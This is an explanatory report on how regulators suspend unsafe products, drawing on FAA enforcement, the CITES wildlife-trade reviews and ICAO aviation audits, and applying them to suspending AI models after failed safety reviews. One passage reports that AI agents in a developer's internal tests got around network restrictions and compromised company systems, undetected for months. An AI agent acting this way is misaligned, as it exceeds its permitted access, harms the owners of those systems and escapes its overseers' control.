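# Suspending an AI developer's deployment after a failed safety review: what international suspension regimes show

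## What suspension is and who can impose it

A suspension is a temporary stop to the sale, trade, operation or use of something that an authority considers unsafe. The authority lifts it once the party responsible has met stated conditions, usually by fixing the fault and showing that the fix works. Aviation regulators suspend the certificates of pilots and airlines, medicines agencies suspend drugs, and the members of a wildlife treaty suspend trade in a species with a country that takes too much of it. In 2026, a US order also took offline two models from the AI developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. There is little settled practice on what should follow when an AI model fails a safety review, whereas the older regimes have decades of practice with suspensions.

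Suspension falls between a fine, which leaves the product on sale, and a permanent ban, which stays in force whatever the company does next. Its length depends on the company's conduct. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Enforcement Actions* describes suspensions for a fixed number of days, which punish a violation and deter others, and indefinite suspensions, which last until the holder shows that it meets the standards for its certificate. The agency revokes a certificate when it concludes that the holder is no longer qualified. A suspension after a failed safety review belongs with the indefinite ones, because its purpose is to keep an unsafe product away from people until someone has fixed it.

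A withdrawal stops further supply of a product, and a recall also takes back what users already have. The EU's AI Act applies both terms to software. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, withdrawal means keeping an AI system that is still in the supply chain off the market, while recall covers returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can disable it there in minutes, but if it has published the model's weights, the files that anyone can download and run, it cannot collect the copies.

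### From flag to reinstatement

An invented case shows the usual steps. Larkfield, a developer, sells a general-purpose AI model called Tern (the AI Act's term for a model that can do many tasks and be built into other companies' products). A pharmacy chain has built Tern into an app that answers customers' questions about painkillers. A poison information centre notices fourteen calls in one month from people who took too much ibuprofen after using the app. The calls are a flag, a first signal that something may be wrong, but they don't yet prove the app is at fault, because the callers may have misread its answers. The safety authority opens a consultation, in which it sends Larkfield the reports, asks for logs and test results, and gives it two weeks to reply. Larkfield replies that the pharmacy's settings caused the problem.

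The authority's reviewers then put 2,000 questions to Tern and judge 60 of the answers unsafe, when the rules allow 10. On day 35 the authority issues a finding, a formal conclusion that Tern does not meet a safety requirement. Larkfield rejects it, arguing that no real customer words questions the way the testers did, so it becomes a disputed finding. A company can dispute the facts, as Larkfield does, the severity of the fault, or the authority's reading of the law.

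Larkfield nevertheless accepts a corrective action plan, a list of fixes with deadlines: a filter within a week, a retrained model within thirty days, then a new test. The new test on day 65 still finds 40 unsafe answers. The authority warns that it will suspend Tern in fifteen days, and does so on day 80. Larkfield must stop supplying the model for health uses. Reinstatement, the decision to lift the suspension, comes after an outside laboratory has run the test twice with acceptable results. Larkfield must then file monthly reports for six months.

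Real procedures skip or combine steps. In most FAA cases, the accused party can first request an informal conference and present evidence in its favour, and a case that began as a suspension sometimes ends with a payment instead. Most suspension orders can be appealed to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, and then to a federal court. Midwest Flyer's *What happens to a certificate when the FAA suspends or revokes it* explains that an ordinary notice of proposed action leaves the certificate in force while the holder responds, whereas an emergency order takes effect as soon as it is issued. Many regimes have a similar tool called an interim measure, an urgent order that the authority issues on preliminary evidence before it has decided the case.

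### Why start mild

The best-known argument for escalating enforcement step by step is the enforcement pyramid, which John Braithwaite first proposed in *To Punish or Persuade* and developed with Ian Ayres in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. Persuasion forms the wide base. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) lists the levels above it as warnings and civil penalties, then criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the top, revocation. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when the company fails to respond, and moves back down when it cooperates.

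One reason for regulators to start with persuasion is that it takes less time and money than prosecution, and an inspectorate that prosecutes everyone will spend its days in court. Another is that companies have mixed motives. Some obey only under threat of heavy penalties, but many obey because it is the law, and treating these companies as crooks from the start teaches them to fight. A regulator seldom knows in advance which sort of company it faces, so it does best to offer cooperation first, answer defiance with something harsher, and forgive quickly, a strategy game theorists call tit-for-tat.

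Intermediate sanctions also make a regulator more credible. A regulator whose only sanction is closure will rarely use it, because closure is out of proportion to most faults, and companies know this. With intermediate steps, the regulator can respond to each refusal. But the severe sanction still has to exist. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, argues that companies find it attractive to cooperate at the lower steps because they can see that the regulator is able to escalate. The severe sanction also has to be usable. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls AI laboratories, recalls that the Swiss financial regulator had voiced concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

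The theory has well-known gaps. Braithwaite (2005) concedes in *Responsive regulation and developing economics* that severe sanctions are expensive and require a capable state, which is a problem for poorer countries. Baldwin and Black add that competition often influences a company more than its regulator does, and that a regulator who has once punished finds it hard to return to friendly persuasion. AI may add another difficulty. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that regulators struggle to justify harsh penalties for an isolated failure because no system of internal controls can prevent every failure. That would tend to keep cases near the base of the pyramid.

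The main weakness of escalation, though, is that it assumes the regulator has time to wait through a few refusals. Baldwin and Black write that where the risk is catastrophic, the right response may be to go straight to the upper levels. Tern was suspended eighty days after the first flag, even though nobody involved was especially slow. Events at the developer OpenAI in 2026 suggest that the early steps alone can take most of that time. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's internal tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of its systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. An outside authority would probably have needed longer, since these engineers worked inside the company and had full access.

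### Why international bodies act on states

A national regulator can suspend a company's product because the company sells, builds or has its offices in the regulator's country. An international body has no territory, customs officers or licensing department of its own, and its powers come from a treaty between states. So it rarely gives orders to a company. Instead, it makes a finding about a state, for instance that the state supervises an industry badly, or it recommends a measure. The member states then close their own markets under their own laws.

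Banking has the same division of labour. As Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, the Basel Committee of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions writes common standards, while national authorities supervise the banks. Proposals for AI mostly follow this pattern. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that each government regulate the developers that are headquartered or train models in its territory. Access to the newest AI chips could depend on taking part in the scheme.

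Acting through states hurts careful companies along with the careless one when other countries close their markets to the whole state. It also makes much depend on the home regulator, the authority of the country where the developer is based, which can order the developer itself to stop. Regulators elsewhere can usually only keep the product out of their own markets, and many countries are not ready to do even that. In an assessment of 24 countries for the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), only about a fifth had reasonably stable arrangements for reducing AI risks and controlling deployment.

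Companies can agree to be bound without a treaty or a statute. New York's banks did so when the United States had no central bank. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the banks' clearing house inspected members that were the subject of rumours, published the results, and suspended or expelled any that failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask AI laboratories at first only to publish who can stop what and who answers for each decision. A contract like the clearing house's, giving an outside supervisor the power to stop a training run or a release, would come later. In October 2026 they could find no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop anything. They also expect that a contract would need a law behind it to last.

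### Acting while the finding is in dispute

Larkfield disputed the finding on day 35, and Tern stayed on sale for another 45 days. Whether that was wise depends on what a mistake would have cost in either direction. Let p be the probability that the finding is right, h the daily harm if it is right and the product stays available, and c the daily cost of suspension, counting what users lose as well as what the company loses. If the dispute lasts T days, leaving the product available costs T × p × h on average, and suspending it costs T × c. T appears on both sides and drops out. The authority should suspend if

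p × h > c

If p = 0.2, h = 50 and c = 5, the expected harm is 0.2 × 50 = 10 a day, which is more than 5, so the authority should suspend. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them for a real AI model. The authority should suspend at any p above c/h, which here is 0.1. This result is uncomfortable because at p = 0.2 the finding is wrong in four out of five such cases, and the authority will have stopped a safe product.

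Courts face a similar problem with preliminary injunctions, which are orders that hold until a trial. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a US appeals court ruling on a dispute over surgical staplers, wrote that a judge should choose the course that minimises the harm from being mistaken. His formula counts the harm of stopping only if the stop turns out to be an error, so it multiplies c by (1 − p). With the figures above, the comparison becomes 10 against 4 instead of 10 against 5. The simpler rule counts c in full, because patients who lose a useful product lose it whether or not the finding was right. The two rules nearly agree when c is small, but at c = 40 the simpler rule requires p above 0.8, while Posner's requires p above only about 0.44. Posner also warned that judges usually cannot put numbers on these factors, and offered the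 formula as an aid to thought. The party that won the injunction had posted a bond of $5 million, which is one way to make whoever asks for an early stop pay for a mistake.

A small chance of irreversible harm can justify a suspension. If p falls to 0.05, the expected harm is 2.5 a day, so Tern should stay on sale. But if a correct finding also means a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of an irreversible loss of 100,000, h rises by 100 to 150. The expected harm is then 0.05 × 150 = 7.5 a day, and the authority should suspend.

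Irreversibility also explains why a temporary stop can be better than any final decision. Economists call the gain from delaying an irreversible step until more is known quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the standard example of a forest that could be cleared for farmland. The value of the farmland is known, the value of the forest is not, and clearing can't be undone, so it may be better to wait. Suppose, then, that the authority must either clear Tern for good or ban it for good. The finding has a 0.1 chance of being right, in which case leaving Tern available leads within days to an irreversible loss of 1,000. Clearing Tern therefore has an expected loss of 100, while a ban causes a loss of 200, so the authority clears it. But a ten-day suspension, long enough for a decisive test, causes a loss of only 50, plus an average of 20 because a ban follows one time in ten.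 The total expected loss is 70, which is 30 less than from clearing Tern, and that difference is the quasi-option value.

It exists only if the authority learns something in those ten days. A suspended product produces no new user reports, so the authority has to learn from tests. Suspension is also not always reversible for the company. The stapler supplier was already failing when the court bound it to its distributor, and Posner counted the risk of pushing a firm into bankruptcy among the costs of an injunction. Customers who move to a rival during a suspension may not come back, and c should include that potential loss.

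When h is uncertain, the authority should use its average, not its most likely value. Suppose the daily harm is 10 with probability 0.9 and 410 with probability 0.1, which makes the average 50. With p = 0.2 and c = 5, the expected harm is 0.2 × 50 = 10, so suspension is still worthwhile. An official who uses the most likely value gets 0.2 × 10 = 2 and leaves the product on sale. If the probabilities of the different harm levels are also unknown, suspension is still worthwhile when the average harm exceeds 5 / 0.2 = 25, and people can at least argue about whether it does.

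### Diffuse harm

Both p and h are especially hard to determine for diffuse harm, which is small or uncertain for each victim but large in total, and hard to trace to one product or party. If Tern's advice were slightly too generous, and stomach bleeding among its ten million users rose from 100 to 103 cases a year per 100,000 people, there would be 300 extra cases a year.

The first obstacle is detection. A hospital serving 100,000 of these users would see about three more cases, but its yearly count varies by ten or so through chance alone. Only someone who pooled the records of all ten million users could hope to notice the increase, and such pooling is rare for AI. The World Internet Conference assessment found stable arrangements for reporting and sharing incidents in only about a quarter of its 24 countries. Fisheries regulators have long had the same problem. In the English case that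 Baldwin and Black studied, inspectors could check only a small share of boats and landings, so the system relied on skippers to report their own catches. Nobody could tell how many breaches went unseen.

The harm is also hard to attribute. Of every 103 patients, 100 would have fallen ill anyway, so for any one of them the app is probably not the cause. The fault may also lie with Tern, with the pharmacy's settings or with the way the two work together. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" includes a death or serious harm to a person's health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly, which assumes that someone can link the harm to the system. The Act's term "widespread infringement", as described on the European Commission page, fits such cases better because it covers unlawful acts that harm the collective interests of people in several member states.

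The last obstacle is that victims are unlikely to complain. Most of the patients would never suspect the app. People who lose money may know about it and still do nothing. If ten million people each lose two cents a day, the total is 200,000 euros a day, but none of them will write to a regulator over two cents. A procedure that starts only after complaints may therefore never start.

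## Wildlife trade: the CITES Review of Significant Trade

In the wildlife trade, a review can begin without a complaint. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES), in force since 1975, requires its member states to report their trade in listed species every year, and its committees search those reports for exports that look too high. *Summary of the 20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties* (Harris, Botchwey and colleagues, 2025) gives the totals as 185 member states and more than 40,900 listed species.

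The treaty sorts these species into lists called appendices. The Congressional Research Service's *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* explains that Appendix I covers species threatened with extinction, which members may not trade commercially. Appendix II covers species that may not be in danger yet but would decline if nobody controlled the trade. The Review of Significant Trade deals only with Appendix II, where trade is legal and the question is how much of it a species can bear.

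### The duty to show that trade is harmless

Before a state exports an Appendix II animal or plant, its Scientific Authority must advise that the export will not harm the survival of the species. CITES calls this advice a non-detriment finding. Under Article IV, a separate Management Authority may not issue the export permit without it. The Scientific Authority must also monitor total exports and advise on limits that keep the species, throughout its range, at a level consistent with its role in the ecosystem. A state can therefore breach the treaty long before a species is close to extinction.

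An invented example shows why the total matters. A country has 10,000 lizards of one species, and births exceed natural deaths by 8 per cent a year. Ten exporters each ship 100 lizards a year. Any one of them can truthfully say that 100 is far below the 800 that the population replaces. Together, though, they take 1,000. In the first year the population falls only to 9,800, a change that a field survey would probably miss. But a smaller population replaces fewer animals, so the losses grow. After t years the number of lizards left is

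12,500 − 2,500 × 1.08^t

which reaches zero after about 21 years. Nobody could point to a shipment that did the damage.

Many states do not do this work properly. In the preamble to CITES's *Resolución Conf. 12.8 (Rev. CoP18)*, the current rules for the review, the members express concern that some governments permit exports without population assessments or monitoring, and that information on the biological status of many species is often missing. The review is meant to find and correct these cases.

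### From trade data to suspension

The review began in 1992. CITES members replaced its original rules in 2002 and last amended the current ones in 2019. A secretariat in Geneva prepares the cases, and two scientific bodies, the Animals Committee and the Plants Committee, judge them. Only the Standing Committee can recommend a suspension under the review. It is made up of states that represent the world's regions, and it runs the treaty's business between the large conferences held about every three years.

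| Step | Who acts or decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and analysis of trade data | Secretariat or its consultants | Work starts within 90 days of each conference |
| Selection of cases | Animals or Plants Committee | First regular meeting after the conference |
| Request for the scientific basis of exports | Secretariat | Within 30 days of selection; the state has 60 days to reply |
| Categorisation and recommendations | Animals or Plants Committee | Second meeting after the conference; the Secretariat sends them within 30 days |
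| Carrying out the recommendations | Exporting state | Set case by case, normally at least 90 days |
| Check on whether the state has complied | Secretariat, after consulting the scientific committee | Once the state reports or the deadline passes |
| Suspension or another measure | Standing Committee | Next regular meeting, or between meetings |
| Lifting | Standing Committee | None, but it reviews suspensions older than two years |

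Each case pairs one species with one country, so poor management in one state does not by itself stop exports from its neighbours. To select the pairs, analysts search the latest five years of exports for large volumes, large volumes of globally threatened species, and sharp increases. These criteria only flag possible problems, since a country may export many animals because it has many. The scientific committee therefore takes forward only a limited number of pairs, those of greatest concern. Between the regular selections, anyone with new evidence of an urgent problem can ask for a pair to be added, and the committee decides by correspondence.

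The Secretariat then writes to the exporting state, explains why the committee chose it and asks for the science behind its exports. The Secretariat also explains what happens if the state doesn't answer and says that it will publish any reply. Meanwhile, the Secretariat or a consultant writes a report on the species and provisionally sorts the case into one of three categories. CITES's *Evaluation of the Review of Significant Trade* (2016) lists these as "action is needed", "unknown status" and "less concern". When the scientific committee meets, it must move every case of unknown status into one of the other two categories and give its reasons. A case of less concern leaves the review. "Action is needed" amounts to a finding that the state is not meeting its duty under Article IV.

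The state then receives a list of recommendations, which works as a corrective action plan. The state must be able to carry out each recommendation in the time allowed, and the committee must be able to measure whether it has. Some recommendations, such as building the country's ability to survey its wildlife, take years. Quicker ones, such as a provisional export quota or a minimum size for exported animals, serve as interim measures and normally lapse once the slower ones fall due.

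If the state does not comply, the Secretariat proposes a response to the Standing Committee, with suspension as a last resort. A suspension is formally a recommendation to all members to stop trading in that species with that state. It has force only where importing countries have suitable laws. According to Harris and colleagues, members noted at the 2025 conference in Samarkand that about a third of them had not taken appropriate measures in national law. The United States also proposed wording to reflect that the Standing Committee's recommendations are not binding.

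The procedure is slow. The Samarkand conference ended on 5 December 2025, and the scientific committees held their first meetings of the new cycle in July 2026, according to Down To Earth's *Wildlife trade body to meet in Geneva*. States selected at those meetings would receive letters by August and have until October to reply. If the committees meet again in mid-2027, their recommendations would go out around August of that year. With the usual minimum of 90 days, the Standing Committee could not act before about November 2027, some sixteen months after selection, even if nothing goes wrong. Sixteen months out of 21 years may be tolerable for the lizards, but it would be too long for a harm that spreads in weeks, and the urgent route speeds up only the selection.

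### How a state can answer

The state has several chances to change the result before a suspension, but the resolution provides no appeal to an outside body. The state can send scientific information in reply to the first letter, comment on the consultant's report, and supply new information after the recommendations have gone out. If that information suggests that a recommendation is out of date, the Secretariat asks the scientific committee's members to revise it. At the last stage, if the state produces new information in exceptional circumstances, the Standing Committee must consult those members before it decides.

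Ghana had come close to a suspension of its trade in chameleons and emperor scorpions, but it used these openings and submitted scientific assessments of the species. In July 2026 the Animals Committee advised the Standing Committee not to suspend the trade, according to ABC Color's *CITES revisará el comercio de varias especies amenazadas, incluidos tiburones y anguilas* (2026). The procedure is meant to produce the missing science, so a review that ends this way has arguably worked better than one that ends in a suspension.

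A government can also stop the trade voluntarily by setting its export quota at zero. Its case can then leave the review, but it must justify any later change to the quota. If it set the zero quota instead of carrying out the recommendations, the Secretariat and the committee's chair must also agree to the change. A zero quota gives the animals the same protection as a suspension, and the government avoids a public sanction.

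Leaving the review is harder after a suspension than before one. Before a suspension, the state needs to have carried out the recommendations it was given. Afterwards it must demonstrate to the Standing Committee that it complies with Article IV itself, so carrying out the recommendations may not be enough. The committee consults the Secretariat and the scientists before it lifts a suspension. Suspensions do not expire, but when one has lasted more than two years, the committee must examine why and, where appropriate, act to address the situation. According to a CITES report to the Plants Committee, the Standing Committee took up five such plant cases in March 2022 and kept nine other plant cases under review without a suspension.

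### Cambodia's macaques

The trade analysis covers animals and plants that the exporter declares as wild, ranched or of unknown origin, but not those declared as bred in captivity, so an exporter can keep a wild-caught monkey out of the figures by calling it farm-bred. CITES has a separate but similar procedure for animals reported as captive-bred, and its largest recent dispute concerns long-tailed macaques from Cambodia, which laboratories use in biomedical research. Cambodia exported more than 182,000 of them between 2020 and 2024, or about 36,000 a year, according to UA.News' *CITES reports minimal progress by Cambodia in controlling macaque exports*, which relays reporting by the environmental news site Mongabay.

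The evidence against Cambodia was again statistical. *CITES secretariat urges suspension of Cambodian long-tailed macaque trade* (Mongabay, 2025) describes the Secretariat's argument that five of the country's six registered breeding facilities had reported more births than seemed biologically possible. The Secretariat did not have to show that any particular monkey came from the forest. Cambodia had already answered questions from the Animals Committee, but its answers did not satisfy the Secretariat, which urged the Standing Committee to suspend the trade at its February 2025 meeting.

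The committee did not do so. Rise for Animals' *CITES sides with industry* repeats the charge that countries which buy the monkeys were largely responsible for blocking the proposal. Rise for Animals opposes the trade, and those countries may have doubted the evidence. There is still a conflict of interest, because the governments that vote on a suspension may include those whose laboratories would lose their supply.

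In November 2025 Cambodia received six recommendations instead. By 5 October 2026, UA.News reports, the Secretariat had concluded that the government had not given enough evidence that it had fully carried out any of them. Cambodia had been asked for copies of all its export permits but had sent five samples. It had not shown that it destroyed identification collars after export, although a reused collar can be used to pass off a wild monkey as a farmed one. The microchips that were to replace the collars had been delayed from the end of 2026 to 2028. Cambodia was also still catching wild macaques to restock its farms without studying how many there were, and apparently did not regard monkeys caught in public places as wild.

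Cambodia rejects the accusation. A spokesperson for its agriculture ministry said that unsubstantiated claims are not facts. The Secretariat could neither confirm nor rule out fraud or corruption. A five-year investigation by the US Fish and Wildlife Service had found substantial evidence that farms were registering wild-caught monkeys as captive-bred, but the criminal case ended without convictions.

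The dispute therefore depends on whether the regulator must prove fraud or the exporter must prove that its animals are captive-bred. If the regulator must prove fraud, it will leave the trade open when the evidence is inconclusive, much as a criminal court must acquit if it cannot rule out innocence. If the exporter has the burden of proof, five sample permits are not enough. The rules point towards putting the burden on the exporter, but the Standing Committee's decision in 2025 came closer to putting it on the regulator. During the delay, Cambodia could go on exporting monkeys from a population that has fallen by an estimated 50 to 70 per cent over three decades.

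### The compliance route: Mexico and the totoaba

CITES can also act against a state for general failures to apply the treaty. Under Article XIII, the Secretariat raises the problem with the government, which should reply within one month, according to a CITES guide. If the problem persists, the Standing Committee can recommend suspending trade in one species or in all of them. According to CITES's *Review of Resolutions* (2019), suspension usually requires that the problem is unresolved and persistent and that the state shows no intention of achieving compliance. A government can therefore protect itself from suspension by showing some intention to comply, which makes promising a plan useful.

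Mexico's case concerned the totoaba, a large fish of the Gulf of California. The totoaba is on Appendix I, so the Review of Significant Trade does not apply to it. Buyers in China prize its swim bladder for traditional medicine, and the nets that catch it also catch the vaquita, a small porpoise found only in the Gulf. ABC Color's *La situación de la vaquita marina mexicana, a examen* (2026) reports that barely a dozen vaquitas remain after years of this fishing, though Mexican surveys suggest a slow recovery.

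The Standing Committee had asked Mexico for a compliance plan and left the Secretariat to judge whether it was adequate. The Secretariat decided it was not, and on 27 March 2023 it notified members of a recommendation to suspend commercial trade with Mexico in all CITES species. The suspension affected exporters of plants and reptile skins who had nothing to do with totoaba, and gave the government a strong reason to settle quickly. Mexico submitted a new plan, the Secretariat accepted it, and the suspension ended on 13 April, after 17 days.

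The 2025 conference urged Mexico to reach all 101 of the plan's milestones by the Standing Committee's meeting in November 2026. By then the Secretariat accepted that Mexico had met 92, according to La Razón's *México mantiene pendientes nueve metas para proteger a la vaquita marina* (2026). Mexico asked the committee to accept the other nine as well, citing prison sentences and fines of more than 130 million pesos, cooperation with the United States and China that had contributed to seizures in Hong Kong, and new fishing rules for the upper Gulf published on 14 October. Its delegate also argued that it was time for monitoring that respected Mexico's sovereign decisions.

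Mexico disputed both the facts and how others were supervising it. According to Méndez (2026), in *México llega a CITES presumiendo supuestos avances en protección de vaquita marina*, Mexico's report to the meeting described satellite trackers on small boats and the marking of nets as completed. Excélsior's *Batean a México por no proteger a la vaquita marina* reports that neither was yet in operation, and that the new rules cut the gillnet ban area by 86 per cent. The United States reminded the committee that Mexico's deadline had expired.

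The committee compromised. It refused to accept the nine milestones and told Mexico to report again 90 days before its 2027 meeting, but it removed from the draft an express instruction to decide on further compliance measures at that meeting. The threat of a broad suspension had secured a plan within weeks. After the suspension was lifted, Mexico could miss the final deadline and only have to report again. Lifting a suspension in exchange for a plan works only if the suspension could credibly be reimposed, which looks doubtful in Mexico's case.

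The case of Laos took much longer. At a meeting in 2019, Laos was still reporting progress to avoid a suspension, according to *Outcomes from CITES Standing Committee CoP18* (2019) by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. The agency complained at the time that members were reluctant to punish persistent failures. Sanctions came in 2023 because Laos had not acted against trafficking networks and had regulated its tiger and bear farms badly. The Standing Committee lifted the sanctions on 4 November 2026, citing significant progress.

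UA.News' *CITES lifts trade sanctions against Laos* lists what Laos must do before it can export live captive-bred macaques again: set annual quotas for three breeding facilities, make each animal reliably identifiable, reconcile its records and inspect shipments before they leave. The government had inspected 25 shops, ordered six to close and detained 27 foreigners, but Debbie Banks of the Environmental Investigation Agency still wanted prosecutions of the people who run the networks. Conservationists also doubted an official estimate of 30,586 wild macaques, and one warned that only a few hundred might remain. If they are right, exports could resume even though Laos has badly overcounted its wild macaques.

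### What suspensions achieve

CITES's *Annotated Agenda* (2025) for February lists simultaneous Article XIII cases for nine named countries, including Nigeria, Viet Nam, Ecuador and Bangladesh, as well as the totoaba case and reviews of individual species. A country with an open case has not necessarily been suspended. Oman, which was already suspended, was asking the committee to lift the measure, and the agenda listed its request under national laws. Countries can also be suspended for missing trade reports or poor control of the ivory trade, so a count of suspensions would combine overexploitation of species with reporting failures. Suspensions have ranged from 17 days for Mexico to about three years for Laos.

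It is less clear whether trade suspensions help the species. The scientific committees that evaluated the Review of Significant Trade said its effectiveness was the most difficult thing to assess. They had case studies, but concluded that a full comparison of costs and benefits would be complex and would rest on individual judgement. They proposed a database to track each case and regular checks on the outcomes of past cases, and the current resolution includes both. A sound evaluation would have to compare populations under a trade suspension with similar populations whose trade continued, but many of the countries involved lack population counts.

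A fall in a suspended country's official exports is poor evidence that the suspension worked, because the trade may have continued by other routes. Importers may have turned to another country, or the same animals may be leaving without papers.

In 2025, two years into Laos's suspension, investigators identified 35 outlets in two cities selling illegal wildlife products, including ivory and rhino horn, to Chinese tourists. Only six or seven were still active in August 2026. The closures followed work by Laotian police. A ban on official trade could not have closed the shops directly, but it may have given the government a reason to send the police.

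One way to address displacement is to act on every source country at once. In 2025 the Standing Committee had before it an expedited Article XIII case on West African rosewood that covered all the countries where the tree grows. This approach leaves buyers no neighbouring country to turn to for the same wood, but a country that manages its forests well faces the same scrutiny as one that does not.

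The regime is also limited by a lack of time and money. The February 2025 meeting had 127 working documents and more than 200 potential decisions to consider, and Harris and colleagues report that it had to defer eight substantial issues even after adding a sixth day. The United States did not pay its contribution in 2025 but has since promised 1.77 million dollars for 2026, about 22 per cent of the budget. The 2025 conference asked the Standing Committee to look for better ways of handling compliance cases and to report to the next conference, due in Panama in 2028.

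### Proof from the exporter

CITES can act on diffuse harm because the exporter has to show that the total trade is safe. In the lizard example, a regulator who had to prove harm would need to identify a shipment that caused it, and no single shipment did. Under Article IV, the regulator asks the exporting state how many lizards it has, how fast they breed and how many leave the country each year. Failure to answer is a reason to restrict the trade. The rule against leaving a case in the "unknown status" category serves the same purpose, since it stops a case from staying open indefinitely for lack of information.

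The review depends on reasonably complete trade records. Analysts use permits and annual reports to add up thousands of shipments that look harmless individually, so the method fails where trade is unrecorded or falsely labelled. The review also places the heaviest burden on the states with the fewest scientists. CITES members have tried to ease this burden by requiring recommendations that build a country's expertise, and by urging richer states and other organisations to pay for training and field studies. Without that help, a poor country could lose a sustainable trade because it could not afford the survey.

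Trade is also hard to review when several countries harvest the same animals. A shark population may cross the waters of several states, and each state can find that its own catch is harmless, just as each lizard exporter could. In a decision published by InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties, members have asked the Secretariat to develop an adapted review for sharks and rays. The adapted review would start from the affected stock and then identify the states that fish it. Developing it depends on outside funding.

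## Aviation: safety audits of states and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities can restrict all the airlines of a country whose government supervises them badly, and they can ground an aircraft type whose design proves unsafe. As in the wildlife trade, an international body may make a finding about a state, but individual governments impose the sanction. With groundings, other countries must also decide what to do when the regulator that knows the aircraft best insists that it is safe, a problem that rarely arises under CITES.

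Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, each state controls its own airspace, and foreign airlines need its permission to run scheduled flights there. But if every country also inspected every foreign aircraft and tested every foreign pilot, there would be few international flights. Article 33 therefore obliges members to accept the airworthiness certificates and pilot licences that the aircraft's country of registration has issued, provided that country's requirements at least match the international minimum standards. Japan, for example, must accept a Thai airliner's certificate unless Thailand's requirements fall below those standards.

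Article 33 covers individual aircraft and pilots, not designs. The manufacturer's home regulator approves a new design by issuing a type certificate. Other regulators then give their own approval, but under agreements between governments they mostly rely on the home regulator's work.

### How ICAO audits a state

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, writes the minimum standards and has audited states against them since 1999. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, its auditors had examined 187 of the 193 member states by the end of 2024. They inspect governments rather than airlines, and check whether each state has an aviation law, enough trained inspectors, a proper procedure for licensing airlines and a way of making them fix faults.

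Between 2022 and 2024, the auditors used a list of 790 questions. A state's score is the share of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily. The world average was 68.67 per cent. States scored highest on having a basic aviation law, at 78.3 per cent, and lowest on resolving known safety problems, at 57.1 per cent, so many governments have adequate rules but don't enforce them.

The overall score counts every question equally, so it is a poor guide to urgent danger. A state could pass 95 per cent of the questions and still let airliners use landing approaches that nobody has checked for obstacles. ICAO calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety and has a faster procedure for urgent dangers.

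### From a safety concern to a public warning

A significant safety concern, in ICAO's terms, exists when a state lets an airline, airport or other certificate holder keep operating without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international flights. *Discussions on SSC and CAP*, a training presentation by Singh, an ICAO official, gives the example of a state that had not calibrated the radio navigation aids at two airports since 2019. ICAO advised against using them for international flights until someone had inspected them from the air. The airports themselves could stay open.

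The head of the audit team first raises a preliminary concern with the state immediately. An ICAO committee then has 15 days to confirm or dismiss it. If the committee confirms it, ICAO sends a formal notice, and the state has 15 days to reply with evidence or immediate fixes. If the fixes are good enough, the case ends. Otherwise ICAO confirms the concern in a second letter and informs all member states, and if the problem persists for another 90 days, it publishes the concern on its website. A state therefore has about four months between discovery and publication. To have the concern lifted, the state must send evidence that it has corrected the fault, and ICAO may send a team to check.

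A confirmed concern does not oblige anyone to stop a flight. According to a note on ICAO's *USOAP Results* page, a concern indicates weak supervision by the state and does not necessarily mean that an airline or aircraft is unsafe. ICAO gives the detailed findings to all member states so they can take whatever action they consider necessary.

Concerns are rare. Singh appears to count nine unresolved concerns in 2024, eight of them in air navigation, and ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly* (2025) records one new concern from 15 safety audits that year.

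Russia has disputed its significant safety concern since 2022. After Western sanctions required leasing companies to take back their aircraft, Russia entered many of them in its own register while they were still on foreign ones. On 15 June 2022 ICAO told its members that this double registration cast doubt on the validity of the aircraft's airworthiness certificates, and three months later it made the warning public. The Russian Federation's *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025) asked the ICAO Assembly to stop what it called a political use of the procedure. It argued that ICAO had sent no auditors, that Russia had scored 80.69 per cent in its last full audit, in 2014–2015, and that its airliners had 1.6 accidents per million departures in 2020–2024, below the average of 2.0 for ICAO members.

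These figures don't refute the finding. An audit from 2015 can't show who was responsible for maintaining a leased Boeing in 2022, and ICAO's procedure lets it identify a concern from documents at any time. Russia has a better argument about scope. Thousands of its aircraft have only one registration, yet the public warning covers airworthiness in Russia as a whole. A warning limited to aircraft with two registrations would have been fairer and more useful to passengers.

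### Sanctions by the United States and the European Union

The two best-known sanctions are the US category rating and the EU air safety list. The US regulator, the FAA, does its own audits of foreign regulators against ICAO's standards, and puts countries that meet them in Category 1 and those that don't in Category 2. The rating applies to the whole country rather than to individual airlines, and some proposals for AI would copy this model. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and US airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under a US flight number.

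A poor FAA rating stops a country's airlines from adding flights to the United States but lets existing flights continue under closer FAA watch. This is odd as a safety measure, because government supervision that is too weak for new flights is presumably too weak for existing ones. The rating works mainly by costing the country's airlines money, in the hope that they will press their government to improve.

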